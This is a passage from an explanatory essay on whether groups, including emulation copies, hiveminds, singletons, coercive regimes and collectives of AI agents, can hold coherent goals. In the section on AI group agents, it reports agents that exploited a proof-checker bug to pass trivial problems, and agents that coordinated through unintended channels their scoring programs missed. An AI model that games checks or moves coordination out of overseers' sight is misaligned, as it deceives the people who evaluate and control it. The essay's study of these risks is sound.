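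The scheme would supply the enforcement that the contract between Upham and Lowick needed, but two lineages with different goals would still have to decide which terms to accept. Shulman thinks that many superorganisms could combine in this way into a singleton. The result could loosely be called a hyperorganism, but Shulman's terms are more precise, because "superorganism" describes the members' willingness to sacrifice themselves and "singleton" describes who makes the highest-level decisions.

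Competition might produce a population with quite inhuman values before any agreement stopped it, so Shulman recommends selecting and testing the earliest emulations for benevolence.

### Copies that drift apart

Two copies start with the same goals but then have different experiences. Suppose each copy's loyalty to the group, on a 100-point scale, shifts at random by about one point a month. If the shifts are independent, the typical gap between two copies grows with the square root of time and reaches about 7 points after two years. Shulman's remedy is for members to accept deletion after a limited time. If the group replaces every copy after a week, the typical gap reaches only 0.7 points.

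Frequent replacement also destroys whatever the copies have learned. To keep a skill that takes two years to learn, the group must save a new state from a copy that has run for two years, and that copy will typically have moved about 5 points from where it began. Copies made from it will agree with one another but not with the group's founders, so deleting copies protects unity better than it protects coherence over time. The group could train a thousand copies and keep the one whose loyalty had changed least, provided its tests could tell real loyalty from a good imitation.

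Copying also preserves any inconsistency in the original. A million copies of someone who cannot decide between her career and her family will all have the same difficulty, and different copies may resolve it differently.

Similarity does help members coordinate. If fresh copies of one person ran the two offices stuck with an old computer program, and knew they were copies, each could expect the other to reason as she did, and both would switch. These expectations would become less reliable as the copies' experiences diverged.

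### Goals that refer to oneself

Even copies that haven't diverged can want incompatible things. Suppose Mira, an emulation, is about to become two copies, B and C, who will have only one computer between them. Running on it all the time is worth 10 to a copy. If they take turns, each gets only 4, because switching wastes time. Before she is copied, Mira cares equally about both.

| Arrangement | Value to Mira beforehand | Value to B | Value to C |
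|---|---|---|---|
| B runs all the time | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| C runs all the time | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| They take turns | 8 | 4 | 4 |

B and C have the same memories and character, and both would say "I want to keep running." But each copy means itself by "I", so they rank the first two arrangements in opposite orders. They have the same utilities as Upham and Lowick in the choice between a school and a shared bus. Like the villages, both copies would rather toss a coin than share, but the loser would then have a strong reason to break the agreement.

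The conflict disappears if Mira's goal doesn't refer to herself in this way. If she wants to prove a theorem and doesn't mind which copy does it, or wants at least one copy of herself to survive, B and C can rank the arrangements the same way. Philosophers call a goal indexical if it depends on who holds it. Most people have many such goals, including staying alive and being with their own children. In a clonal group of animals, a gene does equally well whichever member passes it on, but a copied person keeps motives that evolved when each person had only one body.

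Shulman recognises the problem and distinguishes caring about one's copy-descendants, as Mira does, from caring about one's copy-siblings, as B would have to care about C. He argues that if Mira cares equally about B and C, she has a reason to make them care equally about each other, because she will probably do best if they do. This is a good reason for her to undergo suitable training before the copying, if such training exists. After the copying, however, B would gain most if only C were trained.

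Some people might need no training to accept deletion when a copy of them survives. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. But as Shulman notes, the survey asked only about a copy that continues from the person's final state. Someone willing to use the machine might still refuse deletion if her only surviving copy had been made the night before. Shulman suggests that people who care about psychological similarity might see this as no worse than forgetting a night of carousing. That seems plausible, but much less so if the copy were a year old.

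Others might accept deletion for the sake of a cause. Shulman suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times, if other copies could take up her commitments. Even if only one copy in a million refused, about a hundred would rebel. Since the copies think alike, an argument that persuaded one to rebel might persuade many of the rest.

Shulman's conclusion requires only a few productive lineages with such attitudes, because competition would multiply them. The resulting group could reflect its members' goals very faithfully, but its members would all be copies of a few unusual people.

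### Danaher and Petersen's hiveminds

Another way to reduce conflict would be to weaken the boundaries between people. Danaher and Petersen, in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, argue that this could be desirable. In their broad sense, a hivemind exists whenever individual agents together form a further agent of some moral significance, as couples and companies arguably do. In the narrow sense, the individuals are absorbed into the collective and no longer exist as separate agents or have moral value of their own. Danaher and Petersen regard the difference between the two senses as one of degree.

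Danaher and Petersen also distinguish rational unity from phenomenal unity. A group has rational unity if its members' beliefs, desires, intentions and deliberation fit together as those of one agent. It has phenomenal unity if its members in some sense see, hear or feel the same thing. A well-run company may have a lot of rational unity but no phenomenal unity. Danaher and Petersen cite experiments that sent signals from one brain to another as early evidence that technology could provide both. They also mention Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola's proposal for an "exocortex", an artificial extension that would connect several brains so closely that they worked as one.

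Rational unity matters more than shared experience for whether a society has coherent goals. Two boxers who felt each other's bruises might punch more gently, but both could still want the title. Danaher and Petersen themselves mention the conjoined twins Chang and Eng Bunker, who were joined all their lives but had very different personalities.

Danaher and Petersen first argue that we should be open to the possibility that our moral norms are wrong, including the belief that individuals matter most, because norms have changed dramatically in the past. A white European man of the late 1700s, for example, would probably have endorsed slavery. The philosopher Tim Christie objects that the morality of a hivemind would be almost unimaginably different from ours. Danaher and Petersen reply that societies could move towards a hivemind gradually, and that individualism is fairly recent and local,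 since many Buddhists, for instance, deny that there is a self.

This argument gives us a reason to consider hiveminds, which is all that Danaher and Petersen claim for it. The appeal to gradual change offers limited reassurance, because people who have taken the first ten steps may judge the eleventh by values those steps have altered. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that we should want to end up where they do.

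The second argument is that hiveminds could promote four things that people already value:

- Intimacy: linked minds could remove the mental barriers that remain even between lovers.
- Achievement: hard problems increasingly need large teams, and closer integration could make these more effective.
- Impartiality: people who no longer saw themselves as separate would have less reason to favour themselves.
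- Meaning: members would belong to something larger than themselves, which might also outlive their bodies.

The argument from achievement mostly supports cooperation between separate people. A research team is useful partly because its members know different things and notice each other's mistakes, and a complete merger might remove some of these differences. Impartiality depends on how many people join. A hivemind that included everyone would have no outsiders to treat unfairly, but two rival hiveminds could be as selfish towards each other as two people.

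### Three objections to hiveminds

One objection is that people cannot give up being individuals. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that each of us has only one body to act with, so we have to settle our conflicting motives from a single point of view. Danaher and Petersen reply that this necessity depends on current technology, as Korsgaard accepts. They add that some people, such as the philosopher Galen Strawson, already have little sense of being one continuous self. Strawson's example is weak evidence, since someone can feel like a series of short-lived selves without sharing a neighbour's goals. The reply about technology is stronger, and Korsgaard's reasoning might even support a merger between people who had to control one body together.

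The second objection is that communist and nationalist regimes also put the group before the individual, and millions died. Danaher and Petersen reply that these regimes wanted equality or ethnic purity, not a group mind, and lacked the technology to create one. But the regimes' victims also suffered because a few leaders decided what the group wanted. Brain links would not prevent this and could make it worse if some members could send commands that others could not refuse.

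The third objection concerns consent, which Danaher and Petersen think is necessary at least until society has largely made the transition. Critics might compare joining a hivemind to selling oneself into slavery. Danaher and Petersen reply that slaves keep their sense of self but lose their freedom, whereas members of a loose hivemind could be free to leave, and complete merger would be more like voluntary euthanasia. They recommend trying moderate forms of hivemind before doing anything irreversible.

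In moderate forms, a partly merged person who says she wants to continue may be expressing the group's wishes. It might help to fix a date when everyone separates completely and each person decides again. Competition could also make consent less free, because if hiveminds were much more productive, people who stayed out might be unable to earn a living, like the self-concerned emulations in Shulman's market.

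### AI systems as group agents

Operators can already copy an AI program together with the contents of its memory. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that once AI systems are roughly as capable as a typical person at most intellectual tasks, many of them could together form group agents in List and Pettit's sense. A fully automated corporation, for example, might have beliefs and goals distinct from those of its members. People could design such a group, or it could emerge from a market in AI services.

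One possibility is a very large collective of similar systems, which Genewein and colleagues compare to the Borg, the hivemind in *Star Trek*. In the extreme case, all the members would be copies of one agent. They could communicate so quickly that a central planner could consult every member, which no human chief executive of a large firm could do. Similar systems can also combine what they learn by averaging the changes that training makes to them. This might limit drift without deletion, because every copy would learn the same things.

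Another possibility is a market of very different specialists. It might solve problems that none of its members understood, but as with other markets, this would not give it consistent goals.

Genewein and colleagues leave open how much a group of near-identical systems can gain from working together. Human groups benefit from dividing up work and from having members with different skills. Copies can easily divide up work, but specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial and may only involve giving the same model different instructions. If deeper specialisation proves valuable, developers will have a reason to make the members less alike, and the members' goals may diverge too.

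Some groups of AI agents have already split over how to behave. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, but several agents denounced it, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. This was a form of policing, like that in a beehive, but the objectors had no way to enforce it. The researchers think they could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call in a human.

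Genewein and colleagues also see a pattern in other recent incidents. Developers give a group of agents goals, a large amount of computing power and an automatic program that scores the results. When the standard methods fail, the agents often start to coordinate and look for other ways to succeed, and they may open communication channels that nobody intended. The scoring program can miss this because its designers prepared it mainly for behaviour they expected. Agents can evidently coordinate without anyone planning it, but that doesn't show that they have formed a single agent. The intervention test that Jørgensen and colleagues propose could help settle whether they have.

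Genewein and colleagues list aligning groups as an open problem. They ask how people could steer a large group of AI agents, directly or through the rules of a market, and how the group could correct itself when falsehoods spread among its members. Giving every member good goals might not be enough, because a group can have a goal that none of its members has, as the actor and critic together did.

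## Order imposed by one authority or by force

Even copies of one mind can want incompatible things, and human societies contain much deeper conflicts of value. These conflicts could turn out in four broad ways. Under singleton control, one agency has the final say. Under coercion, some members force their terms on the rest. Under dissonance, the conflicts continue with no binding settlement. Under consonance, members keep their different goals and live under terms that each accepts by its own standards. These labels group proposals that different authors have made for different purposes, and don't come from a single theory.

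Singleton control concerns whether one agency has the final say, while coercion, dissonance and consonance concern whether there is a settlement and whether the members accept it. The same order can therefore fit two labels.

| | Members accept the terms | Some members obey only because of threats | No binding settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One highest authority | a world republic with wide support | a world dictatorship | only on matters the authority leaves alone |
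| Several independent powers | treaties that every party keeps willingly | an empire that dominates its neighbours | rival states in an arms race |

Many discussions of the future cover only whether there is one authority or many, not whether order depends on force. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), for example, contrasts a world with one dominant AI system ("monotheism") with a world in which perhaps trillions of systems compete economically or militarily ("polytheism"). But one dominant system could have willing or unwilling subjects, and a trillion systems could be at peace or at war.

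### Bostrom's singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency would have at least the power to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and the power to effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. The United Nations has neither power. Even a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent colonies existed within reach in space.

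A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom's broad sense of "agency" may also cover things that aren't organisations. He suggests that if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to share fundamentally the same values, those cultures and their values would together count as an agency. A moral code that spread everywhere because its followers favoured one another might also count.

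A small example shows how such a code could enforce itself. Suppose everyone meets one other person at random each day, and a trade is worth 5 to each side. Followers of the code trade only with other followers, and obeying it reduces their gains by 1 a day. If a share s of the population follows the code, a follower gets 5s − 1 on average and anyone else gets 5(1 − s). Followers do better once they make up more than 60 per cent of the population, and the code then spreads to everybody. Each person now gets 4 a day, down from 5 before the code existed. But anyone who abandoned the code alone would have no one to trade with and would get nothing. A population could therefore be stuck with a code that every member would like to abolish, even without a ruler.

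Bostrom stresses that a singleton need not be monolithic. It could contain many different people pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and they or their representatives could decide what it does. His definition requires a final authority but doesn't specify how often that authority intervenes. A machine might enforce a few background conditions, such as a ban on certain weapons, so discreetly that people hardly noticed it in daily life.

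### The case for and against a singleton

In Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems. Suppose each of two power blocs spends 6 per cent of its income on weapons because the other does. They would be just as safe if both spent 2 per cent, but neither dares to cut first. An authority that could inspect both and punish cheating would save each bloc 4 per cent of its income a year, even if they would never have gone to war.

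Bostrom also cites a model by Robin Hanson in which rival colonists race to settle space and burn up much of what they reach to go faster. A singleton could limit the race and steer evolution away from dystopian outcomes. If people created it early enough, it could also stop one state or elite from using a technological lead to seize most of the world's resources. Otherwise, that elite might become the singleton.

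The main risk of a singleton is that a bad one would make a whole civilisation bad. Suppose the world has ten states of equal size, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny within a century. The chance that all ten do so is one in ten billion, whereas a world state with the same risk has a 10 per cent chance of putting everyone under tyranny. Yet the expected share of humanity living under tyranny is 10 per cent either way. The argument for several states therefore has to be that failures are easier to repair when some states have not failed.

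Bostrom lists ways in which the existence of other states can protect against bad government in one. Competitors may overtake a badly run state or invade it, its people may leave, useful inventions may reach it from abroad, and its citizens may see that others live better. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly attributes humanity's resilience to its parts having tended to fail in different ways. These protections are weaker when states copy one another, as several European countries did when they turned to dictatorship between the world wars. A well-designed singleton might preserve some of them by keeping varied societies within it, but it would have to tolerate societies that criticised it.

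Critics of world government worry most that people could not leave it. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* argues that people harmed by a world government's policies could not "vote with their feet", and that such a government would worsen the problem of voters knowing little about what their government does. The economist Bryan Caplan warned on Econlib (2008) that exaggerated fears of other disasters could be used to justify a world government that then turned totalitarian.

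Bostrom thinks life originating on Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. He points to the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. The trend is less clear if one counts sovereign states, since the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now, largely because empires broke up. New technology could make a singleton more or less likely. Better surveillance and lie detection would help a central authority, while cryptography would make people harder to watch. A catastrophe might matter more than these technologies, as the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars.

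### Whether a singleton would have coherent values

According to an article on the EA Forum (2021), humanity counts as a singleton only if it behaves roughly like a coherent agent. The two powers in Bostrom's definition don't guarantee such coherence. A world council with one delegate from each of three blocs could have both an army that no rebel could defeat and the power to tax anyone. If the delegates rank sea walls, space travel and tax cuts in the same pattern as the councillors who ranked the arena, the bridge and the clinic, their majorities will still cycle, and Arrow's theorem applies to the council regardless of its military power.

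The council might still solve the problems it was created to solve. It can ban an arms race if a majority prefers the ban to every alternative, even if the same delegates' majority votes on the budget form a cycle. A singleton therefore needs less coherence to keep the peace than to shape the whole future according to one set of goals.

A singleton might also remain incoherent for longer than an ordinary state, because rivals can exploit some kinds of incoherence and a singleton has no rivals. A firm whose departments undermine each other loses customers to its competitors, and traders profit from anyone who offers inconsistent odds. A world council could spend generations switching back and forth between building sea walls and funding a space programme. Insiders could still exploit the cycle, and a delegate who controlled the agenda could benefit from keeping it hidden.

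Shared values would not be enough by themselves either. Two cultures that each want above all to preserve their own way of life may fight over land, just as two copies that both want to keep running could fight over one computer. To converge into a single agent, the cultures would need to rank outcomes in the same order and have some way to act together on that ranking.

A machine with a single, unchanging utility function would have consistent goals, but somebody would have to choose the function. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) objects that every such function favors some values over others, and so settles disagreements that democracies deliberately leave open. Sandberg adds that the idea of a singleton doesn't specify what kind of deliberation would happen inside it. A singleton might be very good at reducing risks and still have a terrible character.

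### How coercion works

Coercion makes people act against their own goals by threatening to punish disobedience. Suppose reading a banned newspaper is worth 10 to someone, in the same units as the punishment. To deter her, the punishment must be worse than 200 if the police catch one reader in twenty, but only worse than 20 if they catch half. A government that watches people more closely can therefore control them with milder punishments, and its prisons may even empty although its citizens have become less free.

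Monitoring a population closely used to require many people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and more than 170,000 informants in a country of 16 million. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will reduce the number of people needed, because it could search vast amounts of data for signs of dissent.

Rulers also need people to carry out punishments. David Hume argued in 1741 that government rests on opinion, because the governed outnumber their governors and so always have force on their side. Even a tyrant has to rely on his guards' opinion to lead them. Honeybee workers may gain genetically by eating one another's eggs, but a secret policeman obeys because of pay, belief or fear of other policemen. If he expects his colleagues to stop obeying, he has much less reason to obey.

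Order imposed by force can collapse quickly when the enforcers stop obeying, as it did in Romania in 1989. Security forces shot protesters in Timișoara on Nicolae Ceaușescu's orders in mid-December, but within a week the army had changed sides and he had fled his capital. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would let leaders rely on a much smaller group of supporters. Machines that obeyed every order would keep obeying even if others seemed about to change sides.

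Besides deterring people from certain actions, some governments have tried to change what people want. In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks, Caplan estimates that more than 100 million civilians died under such governments in the twentieth century. He thinks only a small part of this brutality was necessary to stay in power, and that its main purpose was to turn ordinary people with selfish concerns into willing servants. People did not want to change, so rulers had to threaten them, and made the threats believable by carrying them out on a massive scale. Some victims, such as aristocrats, could not have complied because they could not change the class they were born into.

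Caplan traces the other features of totalitarian states to the same aim. An all-embracing ideology suppresses rival values so that conflicting goals won't distract people, and the state spreads this ideology by controlling the press. Totalitarianism is thus an attempt to give an entire society one set of goals by force. The best-known examples did not achieve this. Stalin and Mao both had to keep purging their own parties, and their successors soon abandoned many of their policies.

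### Succession and stable totalitarianism

Hitler's regime lasted less than 13 years, killing in the Soviet Union fell sharply after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping began moving China towards a market economy after Mao's death. Caplan (Econlib, 2005) asks whether totalitarian regimes had to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky. He thinks how long they last depends mainly on succession. A totalitarian state that competes with freer ones must let its future leaders learn about those states or fall dangerously behind, but what the leaders learn may weaken their faith in the system.

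Small differences in loyalty matter greatly over a long period. Suppose a regime changes its leader every 25 years, and each new leader has a 90 per cent chance of being as committed as the last. Commitment then has about a 1.5 per cent chance of surviving all 40 successions in a thousand years. If the regime can select successors well enough to raise the 90 per cent to 99, the chance of survival rises to 67 per cent.

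Caplan attributes the fall of the Soviet Union to such a lapse. On Econlib (2010), he describes Mikhail Gorbachev's generation as half-hearted Communists and claims that Stalin in Gorbachev's position would have murdered a few million people and stayed in power. This counterfactual is hard to test. The events in Leipzig on 9 October 1989 support it a little, since the police had assembled in force but the authorities decided not to attack some 70,000 protesters. The fall of Ceaușescu, who was willing to kill, is evidence against it, since even a ruthless successor can lose power if his enforcers lose heart.

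Caplan concludes that the greatest technological danger is anything that helps totalitarian regimes with succession, and the greatest political danger is movement towards world government. Under a totalitarian world government, future leaders would have no freer countries to compare with their own, and the regime could stagnate and still survive. He gives a 5 per cent chance that such a government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He admits that this involves a lot of guesswork, and the figure is best read as a claim that the risk deserves attention.

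Herb Kahler, one of Caplan's readers, replied that a world government would have no foreign enemy, which dictators often use to justify extraordinary powers. This would make repression harder to justify, but Stalin's purges show that a government can also find enemies at home. North Korea, where power has passed twice from father to son, suggests that an isolated regime can manage succession for at least three generations.

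### Locking in values

*AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI could remove the problem of succession. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do the work of human experts in nearly every field. According to the report, people could preserve detailed specifications of their values without losing any information, and could build AGI-run institutions that would competently pursue those values. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, the report argues, it could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

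Preservation is the easiest part to believe. Suppose each stored copy of a word in a constitution has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupted in any year, independently of the others. With one copy, the word would probably be lost within 70 years. With nine copies in different places, and a yearly check that resets every copy to the majority version, the chance of losing the word in a given year is about one in 80 million. More copies reduce it further. AI systems also do not age, and operators could restore an earlier version of any that had drifted, as Shulman proposed for emulations.

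Preserving a text does not settle what it means in new circumstances. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* suggests that AGI could solve this too, as though Americans could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and treat their views of the Constitution as decisive. But in 1791 Madison opposed Hamilton's plan for a national bank as unconstitutional, and in 1816, as president, he signed a law creating a second one. Anyone who consulted the ghosts would need a rule for combining their opinions, and would have to choose between Madison's earlier and later positions. An institution that faithfully preserves its founders' principles can preserve their inconsistencies too.

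According to *What is lock in*, Riedel defines values as locked in if an AGI singleton holds them and they never change. Such values are stable, but stability is only part of coherence. A council of AI systems that never changed its members or voting rule could still cycle among the same options for a million years.

The argument also assumes that engineers can reliably give AI systems the intended goals. If they cannot, the institution might permanently pursue something its founders never wanted. A ruler who understood this would have a reason to hesitate, though perhaps not if he feared a rival would act first.

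Forethought's later paper *Persistent Path-Dependence* considers it fairly likely that events within the lifetimes of people now alive will have extremely persistent effects. Besides institutions enforced by AGI, the causes it lists include a global concentration of power, the settlement of space and the first immortal beings. Death has so far limited how long any ruler or generation can hold power, but an immortal dictator would not need a successor. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that advanced AI might let people make binding commitments that last indefinitely.

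Such an order could arise without a conquest. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes how humanity could lose control through many small delegations, each of which seemed reasonable to whoever made it. A lock-in could also begin with a fair treaty. If every living person accepted a permanent constitution and had machines enforce it, the founders would live under terms they had chosen. If their descendants rejected those terms but could not change them, the order would have moved from consonance to coercion even though its laws had stayed the same.

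### Agreement that people only pretend to

A government that punishes dissent also makes it hard to find out what people want. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's wishes because of social or political pressure. He discusses an example from a 1978 essay by Václav Havel, in which a greengrocer in communist Czechoslovakia puts a sign reading "Workers of the world, unite!" among his onions and carrots. The greengrocer has probably never thought about the slogan. He displays it to show that he is obedient and wants to be left alone. Since other shopkeepers do the same, the street appears to be full of loyal communists, and each sign makes it a little riskier not to display one.

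Kuran (1991), in *Now Out of Never*, used this idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 were so sudden. In an example close to one of his, ten people live under a government that nine of them hate. Each of the nine will protest openly once a certain number of others are doing so. The tenth is loyal and will never protest.

| | Number of open protesters each person needs to see before joining | Protesters in the end |
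|---|---|---|
| January | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, never | 1 |
| February | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, never | 9 |

In January one person in a group of ten protests alone, because nobody else is willing to be the second. In February the police beat a woman's brother, and she becomes willing to join a single protester instead of waiting for two. Once she joins, a third person does too, and so on until nine are in the street. Nobody else's wishes or courage has changed. An observer who counted protesters would have reported 10 per cent opposition in January and 90 per cent soon afterwards.

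The example also explains why governments work so hard to silence isolated dissidents. If the police had arrested the lone protester in time, the woman would have had no one to join, and the other seven would have stayed at home too. A government can therefore look stable even when almost everyone hates it.

The protests in Leipzig fit this pattern. Several thousand people demonstrated on 25 September 1989, about 70,000 on 9 October and more than 200,000 by the end of October. Kuran cites a survey taken after the Berlin Wall opened, in which 76 per cent of East Germans said the revolution had completely surprised them. Even people who disliked the government had not known how many others disliked it too.

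His theory is difficult to test because it implies that such revolutions are hard to predict. Interviews after the event can also mislead, because the fallen regime's former supporters have a reason to say they always opposed it. Preference falsification may therefore continue in the opposite direction.

Researchers can measure falsification while a regime is still in power. In one method, half the people in a survey say how many of three politicians they support, but not which ones. The other half get the same list with the ruler's name added. If the average answers are 1.1 and 1.9, the difference of 0.8 means that about 80 per cent of people support the ruler, though no interviewer knows who does. Timothy Frye and colleagues used this method in Russia in early 2015 and estimated support for Vladimir Putin at about 80 per cent, slightly below the share who said they supported him when asked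 directly. In China, Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg reported in 2019 that direct questions overstated support for the government by about 25 percentage points.

The Russian result suggests that some agreement under an authoritarian government may be sincere, even when state television has produced it. But neither method can measure how people would answer if they had heard the government's critics.

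Preference falsification makes coerced unity look like coherence and fidelity. Everyone acts together and professes the same values, so a model of the society as one agent may predict it very well, but the model would fail if an intervention made protest safer. In Jørgensen and colleagues' terms, a test that never changes the level of fear covers too few interventions to distinguish a country with shared goals from one whose people are all pretending to share them.

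### Where accepted enforcement ends and coercion begins

One reply is that every legal order coerces someone, including the thieves it imprisons. The American lawyer Robert Hale argued in 1923 that even ordinary property law is coercive, because it threatens anyone who takes food without paying and so forces people without property to work on others' terms. If any threat of force counts as coercion, every society relies on it, so calling a society coercive does not distinguish a police state from a peaceful town.

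A more useful definition is that order is imposed when members would refuse it if they followed their own goals. Suppose 100 households in a valley need a flood barrier. Each payment of 10 produces protection worth 20, shared equally among all the households, so a household gets back only 0.2 from its own payment. Left to themselves, none of them pays. If the town fines everyone who refuses, they all pay 10 and get 20. The threat of a fine changes what the households do, but every household would rather have the fine than no barrier, even though each would avoid paying if it could.

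Now suppose one more household lives on a hill that no flood can reach. The same rule costs it 10 and gives it nothing. The same fine therefore enforces terms that the valley households accept, but coerces the household on the hill. A refund would end the coercion and cost each valley household only 0.1. Refunds work less well when the objection is moral. A pacifist who has to pay for an army may consider no sum adequate compensation.

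People sometimes choose to live under enforcement. In a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, participants contributed to a common fund. In each of 30 rounds, they chose between a group whose members could punish one another and a group without punishment. Only about a third chose the group with punishment at first, but more than nine in ten did by the end, because members of the other group had mostly stopped contributing. Participants could switch groups in any round, so fear alone cannot explain why they stayed.

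People who accept enforcement are also more likely than people who are coerced to obey when nobody is watching. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished being obliged to hand money to a gunman from having an obligation to pay a tax. People who accept a rule treat it as a reason to act and criticise those who break it, whereas the gunman's victim stops obeying once the gunman leaves. Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) and found that their belief that the law was legitimate explained their compliance better than their fear of punishment did. A government whose citizens mostly see the law as legitimate can keep order with fewer police and is less vulnerable to a cascade of protest.

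The hardest part is deciding what members should compare the existing order with. Hobbes compared government with a war of all against all, and by that standard nearly any dictatorship is acceptable. A ruler can also make his terms look better by threatening something worse. A village that accepts a bad bargain because its neighbour would otherwise burn its crops is not accepting it in the relevant sense. It seems reasonable to leave out of the comparison any harm the stronger party would itself inflict, but people will still disagree about what each member deserves to start with. The household on the hill might reasonably say it owes nothing, and its neighbours might answer that it uses the valley's roads.

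Staying in a country is weak evidence that a person accepts its government. Hume compared a poor peasant who stays in his country to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Departures are better evidence of what people think of their government. More than two and a half million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall to stop them. Robert Nozick made the freedom to leave central to his utopia. Under a world government, people would have nowhere else to go, which would remove both this evidence and the protection that being able to leave gives them.

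A government might also make people want what it imposes. Bostrom lists mind control among the technologies that could make a singleton permanently stable, and schools and newspapers can also shape what people want, though more slowly. If the effort succeeded completely, citizens' own values would lead them to accept the terms, and no survey would find any falsification. The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed that people's acceptance of a justification for power should not count if the power itself produced that acceptance. This excludes the clearest cases of indoctrination, but every society teaches its children to approve of some of its rules. One can at least ask whether people would still accept the rules if they understood how they came to approve of them and could hear the arguments against them.

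*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* warns that an AI system with enough influence could make coordination look easy by forcing or nudging people with different values towards conformity. Peace would not show that the system had avoided this because, as Sandberg points out, a totalitarian state can be peaceful, and so can a world in which rivals hold back because each could destroy the other. To learn whether people accepted their authority, rulers would have to let them vote in secret, read what they liked and organise an opposition without fear. If rulers suspected that they would dislike the answer, they could withhold these freedoms to stop anyone from finding out.

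## Conflicting values without a settlement

A ruler who imposes order by force at least decides some of what happens. Under dissonance, members pursue incompatible goals and nobody can bind them to a settlement, so the result may be an outcome none of them intended. Even so, rivals may trade and keep the peace for decades while each prepares for the others to break it.

### An arms race between two blocs

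The two power blocs each spend 6 per cent of their income on weapons and would be just as safe if both spent 2 per cent. Suppose each has an income of 100, and a bloc that outspends the other gains an advantage worth 10 while the other loses 10. Each cell gives bloc A's result, then bloc B's, net of military spending.

| | B spends 2 | B spends 6 |
|---|---|---|
| A spends 2 | 98, 98 | 88, 104 |
| A spends 6 | 104, 88 | 94, 94 |

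If B spends 2, A gets 98 by spending 2 and 104 by spending 6. If B spends 6, A gets 88 by spending 2 and 94 by spending 6. Spending 6 is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both spend 6 and get 94 each, although both would prefer the 98 they would get if they each spent 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A milder version of the race can occur even if neither bloc wants superiority. Suppose outspending the other bloc brings no advantage, but falling behind still loses a bloc 10 points. Low spending by both is now stable if they trust each other, much as two offices can both settle on the better computer program. But A gets 94 for certain by arming, whereas holding back gets it 98 if B also holds back and only 88 if B arms. A will therefore arm if it thinks B is more than 40 per cent likely to do so.

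Repetition makes agreements easier to sustain. In the original version, a bloc that breaks an agreement gains 6 in the first year but loses 4 in every later year if the other responds by arming permanently. It benefits from cheating only if the chance that the rivalry continues from one year to the next is below 60 per cent. If the other bloc takes two years to notice, that threshold rises to 77 per cent. Inspectors can therefore make an agreement stable by detecting cheating sooner, even if they have no power to punish it.

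### Many players and selection among them

Agreements are harder to keep in larger groups. If each party independently has a 95 per cent chance of complying in a given year, the chance that everyone complies is about 90 per cent with two parties, 60 per cent with ten and 0.6 per cent with a hundred. Punishment also becomes harder to target. If one of ten states cheats and they all rearm in response, the nine that complied are worse off too, so they may prefer to overlook a small violation.

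Selection can change a population even if none of its members is afraid or trying to get ahead. Suppose there are a hundred equally rich communities. Ninety-nine spend part of their income on festivals and poetry, and their wealth grows by 2 per cent a year. The hundredth reinvests that money and grows by 3 per cent. After about 470 years it owns half of all wealth, and after about 940 years it owns 99 per cent, even though no community has attacked another and the ninety-nine still have their festivals and poetry. If there is room for everyone to grow, the ninety-nine are also far richer than they were. If land is limited, the growth of one community must eventually come at the expense of the rest.

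A treaty would help both blocs in the arms race, but the fast-growing community is getting what it wants and has no reason to sign one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith stressed this difference in a July 2025 talk. He is fairly optimistic that better technology will help rivals avoid races that all of them regret, but more worried about competitors whose values themselves give them an advantage.

Some theorists assume that no values give an agent a competitive advantage, because anyone can copy a rival's strategy and use the resources differently at the end. Carlsmith's counterexample is a "locust", an agent that wants only to consume resources and expand as fast as possible. It might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy for anything else could not copy this strategy without defeating its own purpose.

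### Bostrom's evolutionary scenarios

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argues that competition might remove what people value even while it produced more and more intelligent things. He argues against the belief that evolution will keep improving the world because it has already produced minds, language and science. Anyone who can think about the question must live where evolution produced thinkers, so observers would see this record of success even if life had died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began.

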